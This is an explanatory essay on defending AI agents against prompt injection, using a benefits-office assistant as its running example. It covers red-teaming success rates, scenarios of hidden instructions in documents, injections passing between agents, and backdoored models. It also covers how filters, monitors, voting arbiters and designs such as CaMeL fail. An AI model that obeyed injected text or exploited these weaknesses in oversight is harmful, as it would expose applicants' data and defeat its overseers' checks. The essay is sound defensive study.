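0.99^100 ≈ 0.366

The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%.

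This calculation overstates the risk when some targets are much harder than others. An average of 1% could mean that an attack always works on one system in a hundred and never on the rest, so repeating it would not help the attacker. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show a milder version of this effect. The security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

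The calculation understates the risk when the attacker learns from failure. Against Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker failed almost completely at first, found a few texts that partly worked, and then improved very quickly, so its early success rate would have been a poor guide to its later one. Attempts are also not independent if the defender blocks an attacker after a few of them.

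### Success rates in late 2026

Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests, in which participants play the attacker to find weaknesses. It worked with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to turn attacks from these contests into a benchmark. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of the attacks, across 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

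These attackers did not adapt to the models in the comparison. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had targeted, because models usually do worse against attacks written for them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the figures lower than a determined attacker would achieve. The figures can also change when the benchmark does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts. The same model is at 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 results, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios were added and the routing of requests changed.

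Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without Anthropic's additional safeguards against prompt injection. These are mainly filters, which Anthropic calls probes, that check a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter could also block dangerous tool calls.

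| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | To the scenarios, using earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | To the scenarios, with longer training | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
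| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | To the scenarios, with longer training | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer | 200 | To the scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, using a browser | 10 | No, the attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The results for Opus 5 are the clearest warning. Shade's earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against it, while the stronger version succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts. Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker has much greater advantages than a real one would, but plans to use it as its main coding test from now on.

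Fable 5.1's coding results also depend on an unrelated safeguard. When a filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, since the filter could have diverted the most dangerous requests. Still, the filter gave attackers access to a weaker model, and Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

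Models now resist attacks much better when operating a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The corresponding figure for Fable 5.1 is two scenarios out of 14, or about 14%. Anthropic reports results against the stronger attacker only for coding, so these results don't show whether the improvement would hold against a similarly stronger attacker. The perfect browser result has the same weakness, because its attackers had no chance to adapt to the safeguards.

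Defences against prompt injection have improved more for some sources of text than for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the weak point as text that users paste in themselves. A caseworker might, for example, paste a paragraph from a tenancy agreement into the assistant. Models also change faster than most organisations can test them. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with an upgrade on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

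### Cost and detection

Developers reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. Despite their criticism, Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

There is good evidence that some defences force attackers to make more attempts. Anthropic's probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from about 57% of attempts to 13%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average instead of two. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36, and for Opus 5 it did not fall at all. Nasr and colleagues found a similar increase in the number of attempts needed.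 Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries could discourage someone typing attacks by hand, but an automated attacker can easily make them.

The evidence on detection is weaker. The Shade tests allow 200 attempts without monitoring, so they don't measure how soon a defender would have stepped in. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Such a review can find some past attacks but can't count the ones it missed, and Anthropic was judging its own product. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in is also encouraging, but the company responsible made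 that estimate after the event.

Detection is likely to work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. Someone attempting a jailbreak usually has to keep sending requests to the developer, who can suspend the account. An attacker using prompt injection can spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, it would compromise about ten of them, and each recipient would receive only one suspicious message.

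The landlord could also practise on a similar assistant before sending anything to the benefits office. The office's instructions and filters would differ from those of the practice system, which gives some protection, and the first real attempt might fail. Blocking that tenancy agreement would then be more useful as a warning than for stopping one attack, provided that a caseworker checked who wrote it and reviewed the landlord's other documents.

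## Can a system stay secure when its model is deceived?

If a persistent attacker can usually deceive the model, the benefits office also has to plan for what a deceived model could do. In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's NCSC, urged designers to start from that assumption in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks the familiar comparison with SQL injection gives engineers false hope, because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no boundary between commands and data.

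David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its access for someone who has less. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the model. This forecast is unproven, but the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues support it. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool the model can, and should limit the damage with ordinary software. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

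### Least privilege, isolation and approval

Least privilege means giving each component only the access that its task requires. For an AI agent, the right amount of access changes during a task, because it depends on whose text the model has read. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's information should have no more privileges than that person. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* extends the rule to mixed material. If a model reads a developer's instructions, a user's question and some public product reviews, it should be trusted only as much as the reviewers. The same applies to any other model that reads its output. Under this rule, once the benefits assistant opened the landlord's tenancy agreement, it could do only what the landlord could do, which would not include reading case files.

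NCC Group, a security company, also advises developers to keep sensitive details out of the model's control. The office's own software could take the case number from the caseworker's open session and add it to every database query. The model then couldn't retrieve another tenant's file, whatever instructions the agreement contained.

Isolation keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from tools that could do harm. The simplest method is to switch off those tools, but the timing matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn only what the copy would also reveal. Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could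 call. If it loses the tools later, an injected instruction can call them first.

A computer has checked the proof, but the proof assumes that each injection can make only one tool call, that the model can't use the secrets to decide when to obey, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. The standard also doesn't measure usefulness. An agent that can't do anything would pass, and a benefits assistant that lost its letter-sending tool when it opened the first document could never send an award.

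Human approval would let the office keep the tool. A caseworker could confirm each letter before it goes out, using a button that works independently of the agent, as NCC Group recommends. An approval that is too broad, however, can still be exploited. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply, but the approval covers any one use of the sending tool. An injected instruction triggers the tool first, sending Alice's private data to the attacker, and the system then blocks her reply because the approval has already been used. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little.

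Approval also depends on people paying attention. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A caseworker with a hundred letters to approve might well stop reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents an agent called Prudentia that is given the security rules in advance and takes them into account when planning, so it breaks fewer rules and needs less human help.

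### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to some degree:

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It directs an applicant to the right form |
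| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | It commits to reading the agreement and then writing to the applicant |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Each answer says only whether a file is a pay slip |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The second model extracts a rent figure that the first never sees |
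| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program carries the rent figure from the agreement to the letter |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | An applicant's message can shape a database search but not the reply |

All six deliberately give up some flexibility. The team doubts that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models.

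### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) implements the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a small task in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

The planning model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the text to it. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a separate, quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, and the planning model never receives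 it.

Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others, so it treats the address, which came from untrusted messages, as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that checks the tool, its input values and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

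If an attacker posts a message telling the agent to forward the whole channel to an outsider, the attack fails because the program contains no such step. If the attacker instead posts a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it, and the program will try to send the message meant for Bob to that address. Only a policy can stop this, for example by requiring that recipients come from a trusted source.

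CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, which is called control-flow integrity. The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. How well CaMeL protects the values passed to each call depends on the policies, which someone has to write.

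Untrusted text can also influence which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. In another of Dongol's examples, a plan sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are harmless alone and pass the policy check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the outsider learns something about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent such leaks by also labeling values according to the conditions that led to them.

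### What the protection costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its text over six rounds, knowing only which attempts had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective overall. Several of the researchers had developed a rival defence, ROPE, so they had little reason to favour CaMeL. But on four of the five models, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

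*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divided among four specialised agents. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models therefore seem to reduce the loss, perhaps because they write better programs. But these tests ran without any policies, and an organisation that added them would probably complete fewer tasks.

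*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels but has its planning model choose one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides the text in a variable. The planner can have a quarantined model process the variable, or it can request to read the contents itself. If it reads them, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the software then refuses consequential actions such as payments. A separate rule lets information go only to people entitled to read it.

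The design also allows exceptions for very short answers. If the quarantined model can say only yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting, the answer cannot contain an instruction, so a policy could let the planner see it and continue. The team did not test this feature.

The next table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed with nobody attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with security rules | FIDES with security rules |
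|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. Averaged over the four types of task, FIDES completed 50%, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with the rules and 84% without them. As with CaMeL, a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

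FIDES did much better on security. Without the rules, attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the rules, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the team judged that none were real. The team had marked as untrusted all the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The result therefore shows that the enforcement worked with those labels, but the benefits office would have to identify for itself which of its fields an attacker could write to.

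### Extending the designs in 2026

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents handled it as data, but the second included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

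Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with a fixed set of attacks, protecting each agent individually reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the repair reduced it to zero. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without these protections, so the test provides little evidence of how it would fare against stronger attackers.

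Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their software explores the possible paths through the program and looks for any that would break a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planning model to prompt a new plan. The benefits office could use such a check to reject any plan that sends a repayment demand before a caseworker has approved it. The check handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

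*APPA* (2026) aims to make these controls easier to adopt by adding them to ordinary single-agent systems. It creates isolated branches only when needed, so developers don't have to maintain permanently separate models. The evidence for CaMeL and its successors still comes mainly from benchmarks, which can't show how often a live service would refuse legitimate work or how well its staff would maintain the policies.

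### The benefits office with a protected assistant

Suppose the benefits office rebuilds its assistant to follow CaMeL's design. When a caseworker asks it to process a housing claim, the planning model writes a program that extracts the monthly rent from the tenancy agreement, fetches the applicant's record, calculates the award, and writes to the applicant and the landlord.

The landlord's hidden instruction to look up other tenants now fails. It may still deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't query the database, and the program has no step that fetches anyone else's record. The program also accepts only a number as the rent, so the instruction can't be passed on as text. If other tenants' details somehow reached the letter, a policy could still block it from being sent, because the landlord isn't allowed to read those details.

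The system would accept a false rent figure. If the agreement gives the rent as 950 a month when the tenant pays 700, the program will use 950 to calculate the award. The figure is labelled untrusted, but a policy that rejected untrusted rents would reject every claim that relied on a tenancy agreement. A forged agreement could fool a caseworker too, and the remedy in both cases is a check such as comparing the rent with the tenant's bank statements. Hidden text could also make the model report 950 when the visible page shows 700, and a caseworker would notice only by opening the document.

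CaMeL trusts the user's request and shows all of it to the planning model, so text pasted into the request can deceive that model. Pasted text is also the weak point of Claude Opus 5.5.

The office would also lose a useful task. A caseworker might want the assistant to read a letter from a hospital and carry out the requests in it. The planning model can't write a program for this without reading the letter, which would remove the protection. FIDES failed many of its banking tasks for much the same reason. Such requests are particularly dangerous for less protected agents. When Ma and colleagues attacked GPT-4o mini behind the filter PIGuard, they succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 17.3% where the user had specified everything.

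As a compromise, the quarantined model could choose from a short list of actions, such as requesting a missing document, booking an appointment or changing an address. An attacker could still make it choose the wrong action, but couldn't add one to the list. The office could hold every change of address until a caseworker had checked it.

### Runtime guards and the perception problem

Physical systems can similarly use a runtime guard, which monitors an AI component while it is working and overrides it when necessary. NCC Group gives the example of an oil processing plant that uses machine learning to detect danger. If the model misses a hazard, physical sensors, conventional software or human operators should still be able to stop the process.

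*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that this kind of protection depends on a clear definition of unacceptable behaviour. The guard also needs a safe way to respond, such as stopping a faulty train.

A guard also needs information about its surroundings. The benefits office's software can read a recipient's address directly from a tool call, but a guard in a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is difficult without AI. A guard that uses AI may have the same weakness as the component it checks. A rule that the car must keep a safe distance from cyclists doesn't help if the guard fails to detect a cyclist.

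Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem. A policy can check a request to send a particular letter to a particular address, but the position of a click doesn't show whether it will log the user in or delete a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches in advance for what might appear on the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and hidden instructions could not add steps to the plan. But a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead an agent to an attacker's website, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan.

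The team considered two ways to check what the agent sees: comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and asking a second vision model. It also designed an attack to exploit the limits of each. It concluded that any defence against this kind of deception in screen-operating agents will be probabilistic.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI to perceive their surroundings. They suggest dividing a system's operating conditions into small, well-defined sets and backing up the AI guards with simpler or differently built ones, in layers that end with conventional engineering. In an oil plant, the last layer might be a pressure sensor that closes a valve. An equivalent is harder to find for a car on a public road. A simple distance sensor could apply the brakes when something is close ahead, but it couldn't tell a child from a plastic bag, and braking hard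 for the bag could cause a crash.

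## Does combining different models make a system more secure?

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest backing up AI guards with differently built ones, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. The endogenous security school applies this idea to whole systems. Wu (2022), in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, argues that all hardware, software and algorithms have side effects beyond their intended functions. Wu calls these "dark functions" and thinks nobody can eliminate them. Vulnerabilities multiply as code grows, long global supply chains give many people a chance to plant a backdoor, and no existing method can check complex code completely.

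David C is similarly pessimistic about single components when it comes to prompt injection in language models, but the school proposes a different remedy. It relies on what Wu calls the relatively correct axiom, which says that everyone has shortcomings, but people who do the same task independently rarely make the same mistake. Engineers applied this idea to flight controllers in the 1970s by running several differently built units in parallel and letting a vote decide between them. Wu objects that this design never changes, so an attacker can learn from each failed attempt and reuse any method that works.

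### How the DHR loop works

*Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a survey of 85 works on the subject, sets out three axioms: heterogeneity, transformation and redundancy. Under heterogeneity, designers build several components that do the same job in different ways, so that a single flaw can't compromise them all. Under transformation, the system keeps changing, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Under redundancy, the system runs more components than it needs and compares their results, so that it can tolerate the failure of some. The theory assumes these axioms without trying to prove them.

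Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR) combines all three. Suppose the benefits office uses language models from several providers and keeps three of them active. When a tenancy agreement arrives, software sends a copy to each active model, called an executor, which independently returns the monthly rent. An arbiter compares the answers. If two executors return 700 and one returns 950, the arbiter passes on 700 and flags the third executor. A scheduler then resets the flagged model or replaces it with another from the pool. The scheduler also changes the active models from time to time, even when nothing seems wrong.

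DHR's main advantage over a filter is that the arbiter doesn't have to recognise the landlord's hidden text or identify an attack as such. But it can catch an attack only if the executors disagree. The school calls a disturbance that makes them disagree "differential-mode". In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several executors fail together, and if they give the same wrong answer, the arbiter accepts it.

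Wu concedes that DHR can't completely prevent common-mode failures but considers them extremely unlikely. An attacker would have to attack several different executors with precise timing, and even a successful attack might work only once because the set of executors changes.

### What DHR takes on trust

The survey lists the conditions that DHR needs, several of which are hard to meet with language models:

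| Assumption | Difficulty in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The arbiter and scheduler are trustworthy | A program that compares rents can be short and easy to check, but one that compares letters can't |
| Executors start free of planted malicious code | A backdoor from training is there from the start, and resetting the model restores it |
| Executors give equivalent outputs for valid inputs | Two models can write different letters that are both correct |
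| Executors fail independently | Models from different providers may have learned from much of the same text |
| An attacker needs time to compromise each executor in turn | All three models read the landlord's text at once |

The arbiter matters most because the other protections would be worthless if an attacker took it over. The survey recommends either running it in protected hardware or formally verifying it, which means proving mathematically that it does what its designers specified.

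The requirement for clean executors also seems to conflict with Wu's claim that DHR works reliably whatever flaws its components contain. A vote can overrule one model with a backdoor, but not two models with the same backdoor. Two models could share a backdoor if their providers had collected the same poisoned documents from the web.

Voting also protects integrity better than confidentiality. It can correct a wrong rent, but it can't recover an applicant's medical letter that one executor has already sent to an attacker. The office would therefore have to keep tools away from the executors and carry out an action only after the vote. Three providers would also receive the applicants' documents instead of one, which could make confidentiality harder to protect.

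### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose each executor fails with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent. A majority vote among three fails if exactly two executors fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The system is then about 33 times less likely to fail than a single executor. Now suppose that 30% of each executor's failures come from a cause that strikes all three together. That cause has a probability of 0.003, which leaves each executor a probability of 0.007 of failing on its own:

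0.003 + 3 × 0.007² × 0.993 + 0.007³ ≈ 0.0031

The system is now only about three times less likely to fail than one executor, and the common cause accounts for about 95% of its failures. Five independent executors would reduce the probability of failure to about 0.00001, but with the common cause it could never fall below 0.003, however many executors the office rented.

The calculation is a little too pessimistic because two executors can fail in different ways. If the three models reported rents of 700, 820 and 950, the arbiter would find no majority and could pass the case to a caseworker. More seriously, the calculation assumes that failures are random, while an attacker looks for inputs that fool all the executors. According to Wu's theorems, which are modelled on Claude Shannon's theory of noisy communication channels, enough parallel channels can make errors as rare as the designer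 likes, but the theorems also assume that disturbances are random.

### Do separately built components fail independently?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

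The students hadn't copied one another, but many of them found the same parts of the problem difficult. The experiment shows that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities. It covered only one program, and it doesn't show that voting is useless.

Language models have more in common than those programs did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models with the same provider or architecture tended to make more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so the models the benefits office would most want to rent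 may also be the least independent.

The 60% can't replace the 30% in the calculation above, because it covers only cases in which both models were wrong. The study also used ordinary questions and a résumé-screening task, not attacks. Some direct evidence on attacks comes from earlier research, noted in *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), in which automatically generated jailbreaks transferred from one language model to another.

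A designer can't easily measure how independent two models will be under attack, either. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* proves that calculating the exact diversity of two neural networks in this setting is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. It also finds that a common shortcut, comparing the directions in which small changes to an input most affect each model, is not sufficient. Approximations may still help designers choose between models, but the quantifiable security that the school promises depends partly on an estimate.

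### Attacking one member

In 2024 researchers from the school tested whether diversity protects deep-learning models. In one experiment they trained ensembles, each combining the outputs of three models, to sort images into the 100 categories of the ImageNet100 dataset. They created adversarial examples against one member and gave them to all three. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. ADP and DEG are earlier methods of making the members differ, while the school's method makes their learned numbers differ.

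| Attack and limit on pixel changes | Single model | ADP | DEG | School's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.66 | 84.68 | 84.36 | 83.98 |
| PGD, 0.003 | 8.54 | 46.12 | 62.58 | 64.16 |
| PGD, 0.005 | 11.23 | 29.74 | 46.04 | 56.44 |
| BIM, 0.003 | 4.38 | 40.12 | 58.48 | 61.62 |
| BIM, 0.005 | 2.21 | 26.40 | 39.26 | 51.32 |
| SPSA, 0.003 | 66.84 | 78.42 | 78.32 | 78.84 |
| SPSA, 0.005 | 53.88 | 68.36 | 75.50 | 75.84 |

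PGD and BIM use the attacked model's internals to calculate the changes, while SPSA uses only its outputs. The ensembles did much better than the single model in every attack, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But an attack designed for only one member still reduced the accuracy of the school's ensemble by as much as 33 percentage points.

An experiment with object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, tested the effect of diversity separately from the effect of the number of models. It compared two ensembles of three detectors, only one of which was specially trained to make its members differ. On the COCO dataset, an attack on the first member cut the ordinary ensemble's score from 60.5 to 10.7 out of 100, but the diverse ensemble's score fell only from 57.8 to 53.4. On the VOC dataset, the same attack left the two ensembles much closer, at 48.6 and 51.2. Three similar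 models can therefore fail almost as badly as one, although how badly depends on the task.

The school also tried a physical attack, in which a person held up a printed pattern designed to hide people from one detector. The pattern worked against that detector and a second one, but the third still detected the person. The researchers present this as a success for the ensemble, yet a majority vote would have missed the person. A system that accepted any single detection would have caught them, though it would also raise more false alarms.

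Some of the other experiments offer less support for DHR than they seem to. On three text datasets, the team used three methods to remove backdoors from a language model, then trained one new model to imitate the three resulting models. It reports that the average attack success rate fell to 24%. But the new model works alone, with no executors to compare, so this is evidence for a training method. The team acknowledges that it mainly tested diversity and that the rest of the DHR loop needs more research.

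### Attacking the whole ensemble

An attacker who knows every model in an ensemble can look for a change to the input that fools them together. The school's researchers tested this attack on another set of three-model ensembles. They report that their method resisted it better than two earlier methods, but that its accuracy still fell.

Other researchers found that an ensemble's security depends heavily on how it is trained. When an attacker had access to the internals of every member, an ordinary ensemble of three image classifiers classified only 1.5% of images correctly, and one with eight members only 3.2%. Training with a method called DVERGE, which makes the members vulnerable to different changes, raised accuracy to 40.0% with three members and 57.9% with eight. Diversity can therefore help even against an informed attacker, but the ensemble of eight diverse models still got about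 two in five images wrong.

Security also depends on how the arbiter combines the models' answers. Many ensembles average their members' scores, and researchers have fooled some of these even though most members still gave the right answer. This can happen when a few members give a wrong answer scores high enough to outweigh the rest. An arbiter that counted one vote per member would have withstood those particular attacks.

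Randomness can also make a system look safer than it is. One randomised ensemble, tested on a standard set of small images, kept 90.8% accuracy against a widely used collection of attacks but only 18.2% against an attack designed for it. This is a problem for the axiom of transformation, because changing the combination of models helps only if the attacker can't find an input that fools most of the possible combinations.

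The school tested a DHR-style detector against outsiders in a hacking contest that its researchers helped organise, and reports that the detector resisted a range of attacks. But the organisers told contestants about only one of the detector's members, and keeping the others secret is a real obstacle for an attacker. The benefits office could also keep its models secret, but there are few leading providers, so the landlord could test a document on all their public models beforehand.

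### Field trials in networks and vehicles

DHR has a longer record outside AI. According to the survey, industrial internet devices built on its principles withstood more than 950,000 attacks from 40 teams over several days at a 2020 contest, without interrupting their service. That is encouraging, but the number of attacks gives little indication of how many were designed to affect several executors at once.

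The survey also reports that a DHR system for connected vehicles suppressed 100% of differential-mode disturbances when testers had full access to its workings. This confirms that the arbiter worked as intended, but the figure excludes common-mode failures, so it doesn't show how often they would occur.

The largest trial described in the survey took place in the core of China's 5G mobile network, where software separates traffic between parts of the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another. The software used less than 3% of the processor time and memory of the machines it protected, and the service remained available 99.999% of the time. The operator planned to extend it to about 200,000 virtual machines by 2025.

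This trial shows that a large operator can run software from the school without slowing its network, but the system didn't compare AI models' answers. Its low overhead of 3% is also a poor guide to the overhead of comparing models, because each extra language model has to repeat the whole task, so three similar models would need about three times as much computing as one. The 3% also excludes the staff time needed to manage a varied pool of components. The survey recommends DHR mainly for systems where a breach would be very damaging.

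### How can an arbiter compare free text?

If three models each wrote a letter refusing the same claim, an arbiter that compared the words would find three different letters and raise a false alarm. An arbiter that accepted similar letters might overlook a missing "not". According to the survey, majority voting suits fixed, predictable outputs but works poorly for images and text. Simple rules cause many false alarms on AI outputs, while sophisticated ones can be too slow and expensive.

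The school's first reply is to convert outputs into a standard form before comparing them. In the benefits office, the executors could return a rent, a decision and a recipient, which ordinary software could compare and insert into a letter template. This would work well for routine awards and keep the arbiter simple, but the office could no longer send letters that explain a refusal in terms of the applicant's circumstances.

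A second reply is to compare how the executors behave as well as what they produce. The arbiter would learn each executor's normal pattern of memory use, timing and network connections and look for deviations. This could expose an intruder who had taken over the server running a model. It seems less promising against prompt injection, because a manipulated model still runs on the same software in much the same way. The survey also predicts difficulties with privacy, speed and the amount of data needed to learn what is normal.

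The third option is to have other language models judge the text. HeteroGuard, built by Chen and colleagues at Fudan University, uses three fairly weak judges and flags a model's response if at least two classify it as harmful. The team tested all 20 combinations of three judges from a pool of six on responses from five models. For comparison, it also tested committees of similar judges and Llama Guard 3, a single model built for the purpose.

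Flagged responses were up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as responses in general, and the share of harmful responses rose with the number of judges who voted against them. If 2% of all responses were harmful, a sixteenfold increase would still mean that only 32% of the flagged ones were, so about two in three flags would be false alarms. Committees of different judges made fewer false accusations than committees of similar ones for several of the models, but not for all.

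The team scored the judges against labels from a stronger language model. If all the models shared a blind spot, the scores would not reveal it. The team checked the stronger model against independent reference labels and found 99% agreement. But because harmful responses were rare, much of that agreement could be expected by chance. A measure that corrects for this gave 0.795 out of a possible 1.

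Chen and colleagues describe HeteroGuard as a triage mechanism rather than a complete guardrail, which seems right. In the benefits office, a letter could be held for a senior caseworker if three judges vote against it, sent for an ordinary check if one or two do, and sent out if none do. But using such judges as the arbiter in DHR would undermine the assumption the design depends on most, because the judges would be language models reading text that an attacker may have influenced, and which could contain hidden instructions addressed to them.

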